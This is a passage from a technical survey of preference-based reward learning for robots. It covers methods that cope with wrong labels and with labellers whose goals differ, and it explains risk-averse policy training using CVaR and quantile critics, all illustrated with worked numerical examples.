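A filter that uses the reward model's predictions needs a reasonable model from the start. RIME therefore also trains the reward model during PEBBLE's exploration phase, to predict the artificial reward for unfamiliar states. It then carries the policy, the reward model and the network that estimates future reward into the main phase. PEBBLE resets the network that estimates future reward, and Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at the transition when labels were noisy. The warm start gives the filter better than random predictions, but the model has only learned which states are unfamiliar, and people may not prefer those states.

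Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE on six simulated tasks, using five rates of randomly flipped labels, up to 30%. Averaged over the five rates, RIME succeeded on Button Press 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%. On Hammer, where an arm hammers a screw into a wall, the averages were 42% and 26%. On Cheetah, a running task, the two methods earned the same return. Training on Hammer with 30% errors used 80,000 labels, which would take a person about 90 hours at four seconds each.

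When 30% of the labels were wrong, a simpler rule that gradually drops the highest-loss labels, up to 30% of the total, did nearly as well on two of four tasks (74% against 80% on Button Press, and returns of 295 against 301 for a four-legged robot). It did clearly worse on the other two. The 30% cap matched the true error rate, which a real project would have to estimate.

Five students without a robotics background taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They gave each method 100 labels without knowing which method had produced a clip. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward that experts had written, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and significantly outperformed PEBBLE. When 40% of labels were flipped at random on Walker and Cheetah, RIME needed far more labels to achieve mediocre results. The tasks differ, but a likely explanation for the better result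 with the students' labels is that the students disagreed with the experts mainly on close pairs, or about what makes a good backflip.

### Three reward models that select labels for one another

A single reward model can miss wrong labels that it has memorised, because it gives them small losses. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, with different starting weights and different orders of the data. From each batch, each model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses for the next model to train on. Model 1 selects for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1. If model 1 has memorised a wrong label, model 2 may still give it a large loss and leave it out of the set for model 3.

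TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy imitates them both before and during reinforcement learning. The demonstrations keep the policy near competent behaviour while the reward is still unreliable and give labellers more informative clips to compare, but they don't correct any labels.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three MetaWorld tasks with 20% to 40% of labels flipped, and five runs per setting. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks, using one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. They gave PEBBLE and RIME the same demonstrations, and TREND's lead was nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

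The three-model exchange and the demonstration both contributed. On Button Press with 40% label errors, plain PEBBLE failed completely, the exchange alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration to the exchange raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with only the demonstration avoided total failure but did not perform well.

About 80% of the labels TREND kept on Hammer were correct, up from 60% before selection. Out of 100 labels, it therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and dropped 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. A fixed selection rate also removes correct labels when errors are rare. With 20% errors, 80 out of 100 labels are correct but TREND keeps only 60, so it drops at least 20 correct ones. Huang and colleagues recommend a selection rate close to the share of correct labels. Double labels could help to estimate that share.

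The TREND experiments also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, in place of the simulated labeller. It compared images of the two segments, and its labels were wrong 36.4% of the time on Drawer Open, consistent with the error rate of up to 40% given in the paper's introduction. An existing method trained directly on these labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. But on Hammer and Button Press the error rate reached 50%, and TREND performed poorly too. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. A single labelling model probably also misreads similar images in the same way, so three reward models trained on its labels could all learn the same mistake.

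### Limiting the damage without finding the errors

Some methods never decide which labels are wrong. They constrain the reward instead, and none of them puts a prior on label reliability.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) copies labels from one task to another by matching similar trajectories, so the new task needs no labels of its own. On average, 74.9% of the copied labels were correct. To handle the incorrect ones, the reward model outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each step. The loss adds the usual cross-entropy, computed from the means, to a weighted cross-entropy computed from random draws from the distributions.

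Random draws make predictions worse on average. If the difference between two segments' total rewards has mean $\Delta$ and a small variance $v$, the extra loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is never negative, so training would shrink the variance to zero. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that applies whenever the distribution's entropy, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_r^2)$ for a reward with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, falls below a floor of 100. A single reward would need a standard deviation above $10^{42}$ to reach that floor, so the code presumably sums the entropy over a segment. For a 50-step segment, the floor would then correspond to a standard deviation of 1.8 per step.

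The floor is an assumption about how spread out rewards should be, and the variance is a doubtful measure of uncertainty. The extra loss from variance is the same whichever option is labelled as better, so a wrong label doesn't directly increase the variance. This extra loss is also about five and a half times larger at a gap of 0 than at a gap of 3. Training therefore discourages wide distributions more for close pairs than for clear-cut ones, even though the answer is less certain for close pairs.

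The method still helped with the copied labels. The average success rate was 71.2% with an ordinary reward model and 78.1% with the Gaussian one, compared with 83.8% for an ordinary model trained on error-free labels. The Gaussian model did better on all ten pairs of tasks, though results varied widely between runs. It also performed better when Liu and colleagues flipped up to 30% of error-free labels. The benefit may come from the noise itself, which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

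Xue and colleagues place their prior further from the labels, on a code that their reward model computes for each state and action. The code is a short list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model computes the reward from it. A penalty pulls every code's distribution towards the same standard normal. For one number with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the divergence from the standard normal is $\mu^2/2$. The penalty multiplies this by a weight of 100, so a mean of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss and a mean of 0.5 adds 12.5. Fitting a single odd label reduces the loss too little to offset the penalty for moving the code that far, but fitting a pattern that many labels share can offset it. On Cheetah, raising the weight from 1 to 10 and then 100 raised the return from about 200 to 400 and then nearly 600.

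Xue and colleagues train several such models and give model $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\mathrm{KL}_i}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the KL divergence of its code from the standard normal. With divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, the weights are 21%, 21% and 58%. They interpret the divergence as confidence, because a model that has no information about an input would output the standard normal. But a model that has memorised a wrong label would also get a large weight. And if the strong penalty keeps every divergence below 0.1, no weight exceeds another by more than about 11%, so the result is close to a plain average. On Walker, the weighted version was still more stable than a plain average.

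With the simulated crowd of 100, PEBBLE's return on Walker was about half its return with a perfect teacher, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss. The new method also came close to the perfect-teacher result on four other tasks and improved the return on the sixth. According to Cheng and colleagues, it needed about 100 times as many labels as they used in their own experiments.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) bases rewards on similarity between trajectories instead of the Bradley–Terry model. It splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred trajectories and a set of rejected ones. A network learns to encode each set so that random halves of the same set get similar codes and the two sets get different ones. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between the code for the robot's trajectory so far and the code for the whole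 preferred set. SARA has no explicit prior, but it assumes that good trajectories resemble one another, so a wrongly labelled one has little influence on the set's code.

Splitting the pairs loses information. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $B$ belongs to both sets, and nothing records that it was better than $C$ and worse than $A$.

Rajaram and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in existing offline data sets. On one set of hopping data, SARA scored 84.7 without flips and 82.9 with 20% flipped, while a standard reward model fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Over six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the standard model in 16 of 24 cases, by 5.5 points on average. Removing the set-level code lowered scores by as much as 19 points on data of mixed quality but barely changed them on data with many expert trajectories.

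The scores are only a rough guide to reward quality. On another hopping dataset, a policy trained with a reward model whose output had a correlation of $-0.09$ with the true reward scored 90, while one trained with the true reward scored 81. A policy can apparently do well with a poor reward when the recordings contain many good trajectories.

Blending examples is another way to soften wrong labels. MCP, a 2025 method by Heo and colleagues, uses mixup, which combines two training examples and their labels in the same proportions. Mixing an example labelled 1 with another labelled 0 in a ratio of 70 to 30 gives a new example labelled 0.7, which requires a gap of 0.85 rather than an infinite one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues object in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) that mixing also spreads a wrong label to every example made from it. This may help explain why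 MCP stayed near zero on Sweep-Into when one labeller in four reversed every answer.

### Rejecting rewards instead of labels

Xie and colleagues start from a set of candidate rewards, which can be all the settings of a neural network, and use labels to eliminate some of them. If a labeller prefers $A$ to $B$, every candidate that gives $B$ the higher total conflicts with the label. In the basic version, one conflict permanently removes a candidate, so a single wrong label removes the true reward.

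The robust version, which Xie and colleagues call conservative cutting, tests candidate rewards against a batch of $N$ labels at a time. The user sets $\gamma$, the largest share of a batch that could be wrong, and the method removes a candidate only if it conflicts with more than $\lceil \gamma N \rceil$ labels. With ten labels and $\gamma = 0.2$, candidates with up to two conflicts stay. If no more than two labels are wrong, the true reward is certain to be among the remaining candidates. RoDiF applies conservative cutting to diffusion policies.

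The limit has to hold in every batch, not just on average. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a 10% chance that each label is wrong, a batch of ten has a 7% chance of exceeding its limit of two wrong labels. The true reward would have only a 23% chance of surviving 20 such batches. If the same 200 labels were split into four batches of 50, that chance would be 96%. Larger batches are therefore safer, but the robot has to wait longer before it can use the answers to choose its next questions.

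A higher tolerance also keeps more wrong candidates. With error-free labels, a reward that misjudges one pair in ten would survive a batch of ten 93% of the time. The problem is harder because the method queries pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and these may be close pairs. If people split six to four on them, the tolerance would have to be about 40%, which would leave a great many candidates.

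The method assumes a fixed limit on the number of wrong labels per batch. This assumption comes closest to a statement about label reliability, though it is not a distribution. The method doesn't need to identify the wrong labels, and it never uses the current best reward to decide which labels to believe. Xie and colleagues report that it significantly outperforms an existing method when many labels are wrong.

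### When a filter confirms its own mistakes

Suppose again that ten people label one pair and split six to four. The best gap is 0.41, and the four minority labels each score 0.92. RIME would drop all four at its final Button Press threshold of 0.71. The remaining six labels are unanimous, so the gap would grow. If it exceeded 6.9, RIME would flip the four dropped labels, making the vote ten to zero. The filter would have turned a mild preference into near certainty, and the growing gap would make the minority seem wrong. At its final Walker threshold of 0.97, RIME would keep the four labels as long as the gap remained below 0.5.

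Rare but correct labels are at risk for the same reason. Suppose a reward model has learned from 1,000 labels that faster is better. A hundred of those labels are slips, and another 20 favour a slower clip because the faster arm hit someone. If the model gives each of these 120 labels a 5% chance, they all score 3.0, and the filter removes the only evidence about collisions along with the slips. Online training would then produce more fast movements and perhaps more collisions, but the filter could also remove the new labels that penalise those collisions.

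The ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, suggest that the danger is real. On Walker with 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving threshold with fixed ones:

| Threshold | Lowest probability that RIME accepts | Return on Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 98 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 179 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 256 |
| 1.1 | 33% | 468 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 325 |
| Moving | varies | 741 |

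PEBBLE, which has no filter, earned 431 from the same number of labels. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only answers that the model already favours by a clear margin, and it did far worse than using every label, including the wrong ones. A strict filter isn't always harmful, however. On Button Press, every fixed threshold beat PEBBLE's 22% success rate.

The warm start also matters. With 10% errors on Walker, the filter without it earned 688, less than PEBBLE's 749, while the full method earned 909. Each figure averages five runs, with a spread of more than 100 in most cases, so the difference between 688 and 749 could be chance. When Huang and colleagues let each of their three models select its own labels on Hammer, the success rate was lower than with the exchange but still higher than with no selection. This fits the idea that a model reinforces its own errors and that having another model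 select its labels removes some of them.

More labels don't reliably fix the filter's poor performance. By the $1/(1-2s)^2$ rule for random slips, 10,000 labels with 40% errors should carry two and a half times as much information as 1,000 labels with 30%. Yet RIME's return on Walker was 555 with 10,000 labels and 741 with 1,000. A filter that makes wrong predictions early and then discards the labels that contradict them would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

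Rajaram and colleagues' comparison included a filter run on human labels with no added errors. Dropping up to 30% of the labels, those with the largest losses, raised the score on one set of hopping data from 74 to 80 and lowered it on another from 90 to 71. The other four tasks changed by less than 3 points. The spreads are too wide to tell whether the filter does more harm than good on such data. SARA doesn't use its own predictions to judge labels, but it could neglect rare behaviour too. Rajaram and colleagues show that trajectories with a "preferred" label but a low true reward end up far from the preferred set's code because they look unlike the rest. An unusual but excellent trajectory would also look unlike the rest, so it could end up far from the code as well.

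Huang and colleagues measured how many of the kept labels were correct, but neither they nor Cheng and colleagues examined which correct labels their filters dropped. A project can check its own filter by showing just 100 dropped pairs to other people. If the dropped labels were mostly mistakes, the new answers should contradict most of them. If half or more of the new answers agree with the dropped labels, the filter is removing real preferences.

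## When labellers want different things

A labeller who honestly wants something different from the robot than other labellers do will contradict the preference treated as correct just as often as one who is careless, confused or malicious. Reliability models and label filters treat them all as unreliable, because they assume that one correct preference lies behind the labels.

### Six for speed, four for smoothness

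Suppose ten people each label ten pairs of clips, and every pair sets a fast, jerky gait against a slower, smooth one. Six people like speed, four like smoothness, and everyone follows their own taste nine times out of ten. The fast gait gets 58 of the 100 labels. Three models fit these labels as follows:

| Model | Reward gap in favour of the fast gait | How the model treats the four |
|---|---|---|
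| One shared reward | 0.32 | As random scatter |
| Shared reward with trust parameters | 2.20 | As reversed labellers, with a trust of $-1$ |
| Two groups with a reward each | 2.20 for six people, $-2.20$ for four | As a second group |

A gap of 0.32 is a weak preference, but training maximises the score, so the robot would use the fast gait all the time. Trust parameters are worse for the minority, because each of the minority's answers then counts as a vote for the opposite gait. This raises the fast gait's total from 58 votes to 90.

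The trust model and the two-group model give each of these answers exactly the same probability, so more labels of this kind would never favour one model over the other. Pairs in which one robot falls over would help tell the models apart, because someone who has mixed up the buttons will mostly choose the fall and someone who likes smooth walking won't. A trust parameter can't properly represent someone who likes smooth walking. If half of all pairs include a fall and the reward gaps are all the same size, the four labellers agree with the shared reward on about half of their answers, so the model gives them a trust near zero, the same as for someone who guesses.

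### Pooled labels rank movements by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single Bradley–Terry reward represents when labellers differ. They call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The labeller's identity is one example. They prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

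$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The Borda count is therefore the average share of labels that favour an option across all its comparisons.

A gait's rank therefore depends on what else is in the data. For example, if we ignore the slips and add a slow shuffle that nobody likes best, the six labellers rank the gaits fast, smooth, shuffle, and the four rank them smooth, shuffle, fast.

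| Gait | Against fast | Against smooth | Against shuffle | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Smooth | 40% | 50% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Shuffle | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0.30 |

The smooth gait now gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above the fast gait, although six people in ten still prefer the fast gait. Without the shuffle clips, the fast gait would win. Labellers can also gain by lying under a voting rule like this. If those who prefer the fast gait claimed to prefer the shuffle to the smooth gait, the smooth gait's count would drop to 0.43 and the fast gait would win again.

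The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate free score for every option. Robot data sets don't fully meet any of these conditions, so a real reward model won't match the Borda count exactly. But a clip's score presumably still depends on the other clips. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same Borda ranking for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the labels without a reward model.

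Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose the six gain 1 unit of satisfaction from the fast gait and the four lose 5, because the jerks hurt. The average change is then $-1.4$, so the smooth gait would be better overall. If the four lost only 0.1, the fast gait would be better overall, but everyone would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people always choose the option they like better, no method can in general recover average satisfaction from comparisons whose context is hidden, even with unlimited data. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always desirable, since it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

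Ordinary noise is less of a problem. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random scatter to every option, and the scatter meets some mild conditions, the pooled reward ranks options by average satisfaction.

### Disagreement as spread in the reward

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In the simpler version, a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

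$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right).$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the labels, as before. Suppose the fast gait has a mean 1 point above that of a plain walk, and the plain walk has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the fast gait has the same standard deviation, 92% of people should choose it, but if its standard deviation is 2, only 69% should. A movement that divides people therefore gets a wide distribution. Unlike the Beta posterior in UA-PbRL, this distribution doesn't narrow as labels accumulate.

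Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect with $r^2$, the share of variation in reward that the visible features explain. Their main test used labels for chatbot answers, half based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't show which criterion applied. With the mean-and-variance version of DPL, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that the labels depended on information missing from the input.

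On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of DPL, which outputs a probability for each of several reward levels, did so 32% of the time when answers were compared by mean reward, but only 13% when they were compared by the bottom 1% of each distribution. So estimating the spread helped only when it was used to choose between answers.

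DPL draws the rewards of the two options independently, so it can represent that both gaits divide people, but not that those who like one dislike the other. It also can't distinguish differences in taste from carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational answers as hidden context too, and a clip that people judge erratically would get a wide reward distribution, as would one that divides them by taste.

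### PrefMoE chooses experts by trajectory

PrefMoE gives one reward model several "experts", in the hope that each will learn a different standard of judgement. All experts share the layers that process the states and the actions over time. Each then has its own layers for judging how states and actions fit together, where Yuan and colleagues expect people's standards to differ most. A small network called a router looks at the whole trajectory $\tau$ and assigns the experts weights $g_k(\tau)$ that add up to one. The trajectory's score is the weighted average

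$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\tau)\,R_k(\tau).$$

An added penalty discourages the router from favouring one expert on average. Without it, a single expert took over within 1,000 rounds of training.

PrefMoE's router doesn't take the labeller's identity as input. If six people choose $A$ and four choose $B$, PrefMoE must predict the same probability for all ten, and its best fit is the usual gap of 0.41. It is still a single reward, though a more flexible one, so the Borda result applies to it. It could help where people apply different standards to different kinds of movement, but not where they disagree about the same pair.

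Yuan and colleagues tested four experts on recorded data, with labels from 100 people for walking and maze tasks and from 10 people for MetaWorld's arm tasks. The fairest comparison is with PrefMMT, which is the same model with one expert:

| Tasks | PrefMoE | PrefMMT | Offline version of RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running data sets (score) | 84.3 | 77.4 | 67.3 |
| Two maze data sets (score) | 55.0 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
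| Five arm tasks (success rate) | 74.6% | 73.4% | 62.5% |

Results on the five arm tasks were more mixed than the average suggests. PrefMoE came first on three, but on Door Open it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 81% for PrefMMT. Yuan and colleagues explain this by saying that routing helps only when people's criteria differ. As support, they cite a medium-sized maze where they say PrefMMT narrowly won, but their own results show PrefMoE ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4.

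Yuan and colleagues also flipped extra labels on the walking and running data. For each additional 10% of labels flipped, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points, PrefMMT 6.8 and RIME 2.5. In another test, they drew the same number of labels from crowds of different sizes. PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT was negligible with 10 labellers and large with 100, which fits the idea that the experts capture differences between people. However, those labels come from Uni-RLHF, whose published format lacks labeller IDs, so it is unclear how they picked out individuals. They also did not test a single expert with as many parameters as the four combined, so part of the gain may come from the larger model.

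### PREC groups the users

Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC) uses labellers' identities. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim for a small number of policies that suit a varied population. One policy for everyone neglects minority preferences, while a separate policy for each user needs many labels from each and may be impractical to validate. They give the example of medical exoskeletons, whose software must be validated before use. In PREC, users label single segments "good" or "bad" instead of comparing pairs.

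1. An encoder network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It uses everyone's recordings but no preference labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. Each of $K$ groups gets its own reward model on top of the encoder. The system computes how well each group's reward explains each user's labels. For user $i$, the probability of belonging to group $k$ is
$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_m P(y_{im}\mid k)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j \prod_m P(y_{im}\mid j)},$$
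where $\rho_k$ is a fixed prior on the group and $y_{im}$ is the user's $m$-th label.
3. Each user joins the most probable group, and the groups' rewards train on the new membership. Steps 2 and 3 repeat eight times.
4. Offline reinforcement learning trains one policy per group.

In step 3, users also count towards the groups they didn't join, with a weight of 0.05. With 30 users, a group of three would get about 31% of its weight from outsiders, while a group of 15 would get only about 5%. This keeps small groups from overfitting, but it also pulls them towards the majority.

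The tests used 30 simulated users on four locomotion tasks. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, steady direction and closeness to a target speed, and called a segment good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC's groups had a silhouette score of 0.54, where higher scores mean better-separated groups and the maximum is 1. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though, unlike PREC, it had access to the three qualities. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

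Kim and colleagues then measured users' satisfaction with the resulting policies, using the average, the average for the worst-off 30% and the geometric mean. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups beat the single-reward and per-user methods on all three measures in every task. PREC's lead largely persisted when they repeated the test with B-Pref's kinds of error, which altered 16% of the labels in one version and 28% in another.

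The best method depends heavily on how many labels each user gives. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, PREC clearly beat both a single pooled reward and separate rewards when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. At 500 labels, separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. When labels were scarce, the pooled policy was the best or nearly the best for the worst-off users, so splitting a small data set doesn't always help a minority.

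All these users wanted stable, controlled movement to some degree and differed only in emphasis. None reversed their labels. If a few users did, a grouping method would probably put them in their own group and train that group's policy to fall over, so the groups need checking against pairs with obvious answers.

### What everyone agrees on survives pooling

People who disagree about speed may still all dislike collisions. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, split each person's reward into a personal part $r_{\text{user}}$ and a shared part that subtracts $K$ for every unsafe step. They prove that one pooled reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if

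$$K > 2L\,\max|r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. The personal parts of two trajectories can differ by at most $2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|$, so under this condition a single unsafe step outweighs anything else a labeller might like. For 50 steps and personal rewards between $-1$ and 1, $K$ has to exceed 100.

If everyone prefers the safe trajectory to the unsafe one, then anyone who prefers the unsafe one to some third trajectory also prefers the safe one to that third trajectory. The safe trajectory therefore has the higher Borda count, however much people disagree about the other trajectories.

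The condition is demanding. It covers whole trajectories and unlimited labels, and it fails if someone would accept a light bump for a much quicker delivery. Near-unanimity isn't enough either. If nine people in ten rank a safe clip immediately above an unsafe one, but the tenth ranks the unsafe clip higher with at least nine others in between, the unsafe clip has the higher Borda count.

A second theorem, about the personal parts, shows that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the pooled reward ranks everything exactly as that group does. For 100 trajectories, 66% is enough if the group's ranking places at least 50 others between the two trajectories in every disputed pair. When Lin and Brown gave one group ten times as many labels as the others, the learned reward still favoured safe trajectories, but it also overrated those the group liked.

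This bias matters when the pooled reward has to keep a robot safe on a new task. Lin and Brown's method instead learns a range of behaviours that match different labellers' preferences, then trains a second policy to switch between them using only the new task's reward. Across six simulated environments, two versions of the method produced 2% and 3% as many safety violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method given the true safety rule. Adding the pooled reward to the task reward with equal weights resulted in 5% as many violations and 82% of the reward, measured against the same baselines.

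Randomly flipped labels made the new method less safe but hardly changed its task reward. In theory, flips at a uniform rate below one half shrink all differences in Borda count by the same factor and leave the ranking intact. The loss of safety is therefore presumably due to the limited number of labels. The simulation assumed that all labellers shared a safety rule, and real labellers may not agree so completely.

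### Telling noise from differing aims

The first step is to check whether the same person keeps disagreeing with the others. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous forced-choice answers can't show this. An even split could come from undecided people, two groups with firm but opposite preferences, or people who would rather have answered "neither".

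Showing the same pair to the same person again resolves part of the ambiguity. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be how often people contradict themselves and $D_{\text{diff}}$ how often two different people contradict each other. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the persistent part of the disagreement, the variance between people's average answers when the two choices count as $+1$ and $-1$. In the example with two gaits, people contradict themselves on 18% of repeats and each other on 49%, so $\tau$ is 0.61. If all ten people were undecided and chose the fast gait 58% of the time, both rates would be 49% and $\tau$ would be zero. A "can't tell" button shows how many people had no preference to report.

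Measuring $\tau$ for a single pair takes far too many labels. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 6,800 repeats and 27,000 single labels to classify one pair correctly with 95% confidence when it lies 0.15 from the dividing line. In their simulations, which are the only evidence they give, 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats per pair were enough. A robotics project would have to combine many pairs that pose the same choice, such as speed against smoothness. With 50 repeats by the same person and 50 by different people, the example's 31-percentage-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points.

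Repetition alone doesn't prove a difference in aims, since people can repeat a mistake. The second check is therefore whether features of the trajectories predict the disagreement. A researcher can fit a simple model of each person's choices from differences in speed, jerkiness and contact force, then test it on answers not used to fit it. For people who like smooth walking, jerkiness should predict about 90% of their choices between the two gaits, while the pooled majority would predict 10%. If no feature predicts someone's departures from the majority, carelessness is the more likely explanation, although the list may be missing the feature that matters to them. A reversed labeller passes both checks, which is another reason to include some falls.

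A few labels may not be enough to show what a person prefers. Suppose 48% of labellers like speed, 32% like smoothness and 20% guess. Someone who chooses the smooth gait three times out of three has a 90% probability of belonging to the smooth group. Someone who chooses it twice and the fast gait once has a 47% probability of belonging to that group and a 45% probability of guessing. This calculation also assumes that the groups and their sizes are known, but in practice they must be estimated from the same few labels.

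More labels don't help if the features always occur together. If every fast clip in the data is also jerky, even hundreds of answers per person can't show whether the four labellers dislike speed or jerkiness. Finding out requires pairs of clips that differ only in speed or only in jerkiness.

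## Training a policy that avoids uncertain rewards

A reward distribution makes a robot more careful only if policy training uses the distribution's spread. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return (the total reward over an episode), so it treats a movement with a guaranteed reward of 6 the same as one whose reward is equally likely to be −20 or 32. UA-PbRL, which learns its reward distributions using Beta priors, trains the policy on its worst outcomes instead of the average.

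### The average and the worst tenth

Suppose a robot can take a short route that returns 10 nine times in ten and −20 once, or a long route that always returns 6. The short route has the higher average, 7, but its worst tenth of outcomes averages −20. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes, and the choice of $p$ determines how careful the robot is:

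| Worst fraction $p$ | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 6 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 (the ordinary average) | 7 | 6 |

UA-PbRL uses $p = 0.1$, so it would take the long route. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, state CVaR in a form that is easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(X) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-X,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

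Here $X$ is the return, $b$ is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below $b$. For the short route with $p = 0.2$, a threshold of 10 gives $10 - 5\times(0.1\times 30) = -5$, and any other threshold gives a lower value.

### A critic that learns quantiles

The critic, the network that estimates future reward, outputs 32 quantiles of the return for each action, because an average would not identify the worst tenth. The quantile $\theta_\xi(s,a)$ is the return that the robot fails to reach with probability $\xi$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

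For each recorded step, the system draws a reward $\hat r_t$ from the reward model's distribution and computes

$$\delta = \hat r_t + \gamma\,\theta_{\xi'}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \theta_\xi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\xi'$ is a random quantile level. The first two terms form a sample of the return, so $\delta$ is positive when the sample exceeds the current estimate. The loss is $\xi\delta$ for positive $\delta$ and $(1-\xi)|\delta|$ for negative $\delta$, apart from some smoothing near zero.

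Suppose the estimate for $\xi = 0.05$ on the short route is between −20 and 10. Raising it by 1 reduces the loss by 0.05 in nine cases out of ten and increases it by 0.95 in the tenth. The loss rises by 0.05 on average, so training lowers the estimate to −20. For $\xi = 0.5$, the same change lowers the loss by 0.4 on average, so training raises the estimate to 10.

The quantiles combine randomness in the robot's movements with uncertainty about the reward, and they probably understate the uncertainty about the reward. The update adds each reward draw to the future return as if the two were unrelated, but a reward model that overrates one step in an unfamiliar region probably overrates the next step too. Over 100 steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, unrelated errors give the total a standard deviation of 1, while perfectly correlated errors give 10.

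In one of Xu and colleagues' grid worlds, the learned reward per step was about −0.05 on the safe route, with almost no spread, and about 0 in the risky region, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If two twelve-step routes had these rewards, the worst tenth of total rewards would average −0.6 on the safe route. On the risky route, they would average −0.5 if the errors were unrelated across steps and −1.7 if they were fully shared. The quantile critic would therefore pick the risky route if only the reward were uncertain. The actual policy took the safe route, perhaps because the robot's movements in the risky region were also random.

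### Actions missing from the recordings

Offline recordings show only the results of actions that some earlier policy took. The critic has to guess the value of every other action, and training would favour the ones it guesses too high. UA-PbRL takes its remedy from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which adds a penalty to the critic's loss at every quantile level:

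$$\lambda\Big[\log\sum_a e^{\theta_\xi(s,a)} - \theta_\xi(s,a_{\text{rec}})\Big].$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the first term is close to the highest value of any action. If the recorded action has a value of 5 and an unrecorded one has 8, the bracket equals 3.05, and training raises the recorded action's value and lowers the unrecorded one's. If the two values are swapped, the bracket is only 0.05 and has little effect.

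This penalty accounts for actions missing from the recordings, but not for missing preference labels. If a movement appears in a thousand recordings but only one labelled comparison, only the reward distribution can show that its reward is uncertain.

### A threshold that moves with the reward

The worst tenth refers to whole episodes, so the robot has to keep track of how the current episode is going. UA-PbRL gives the policy a running threshold $b_t$ and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it:

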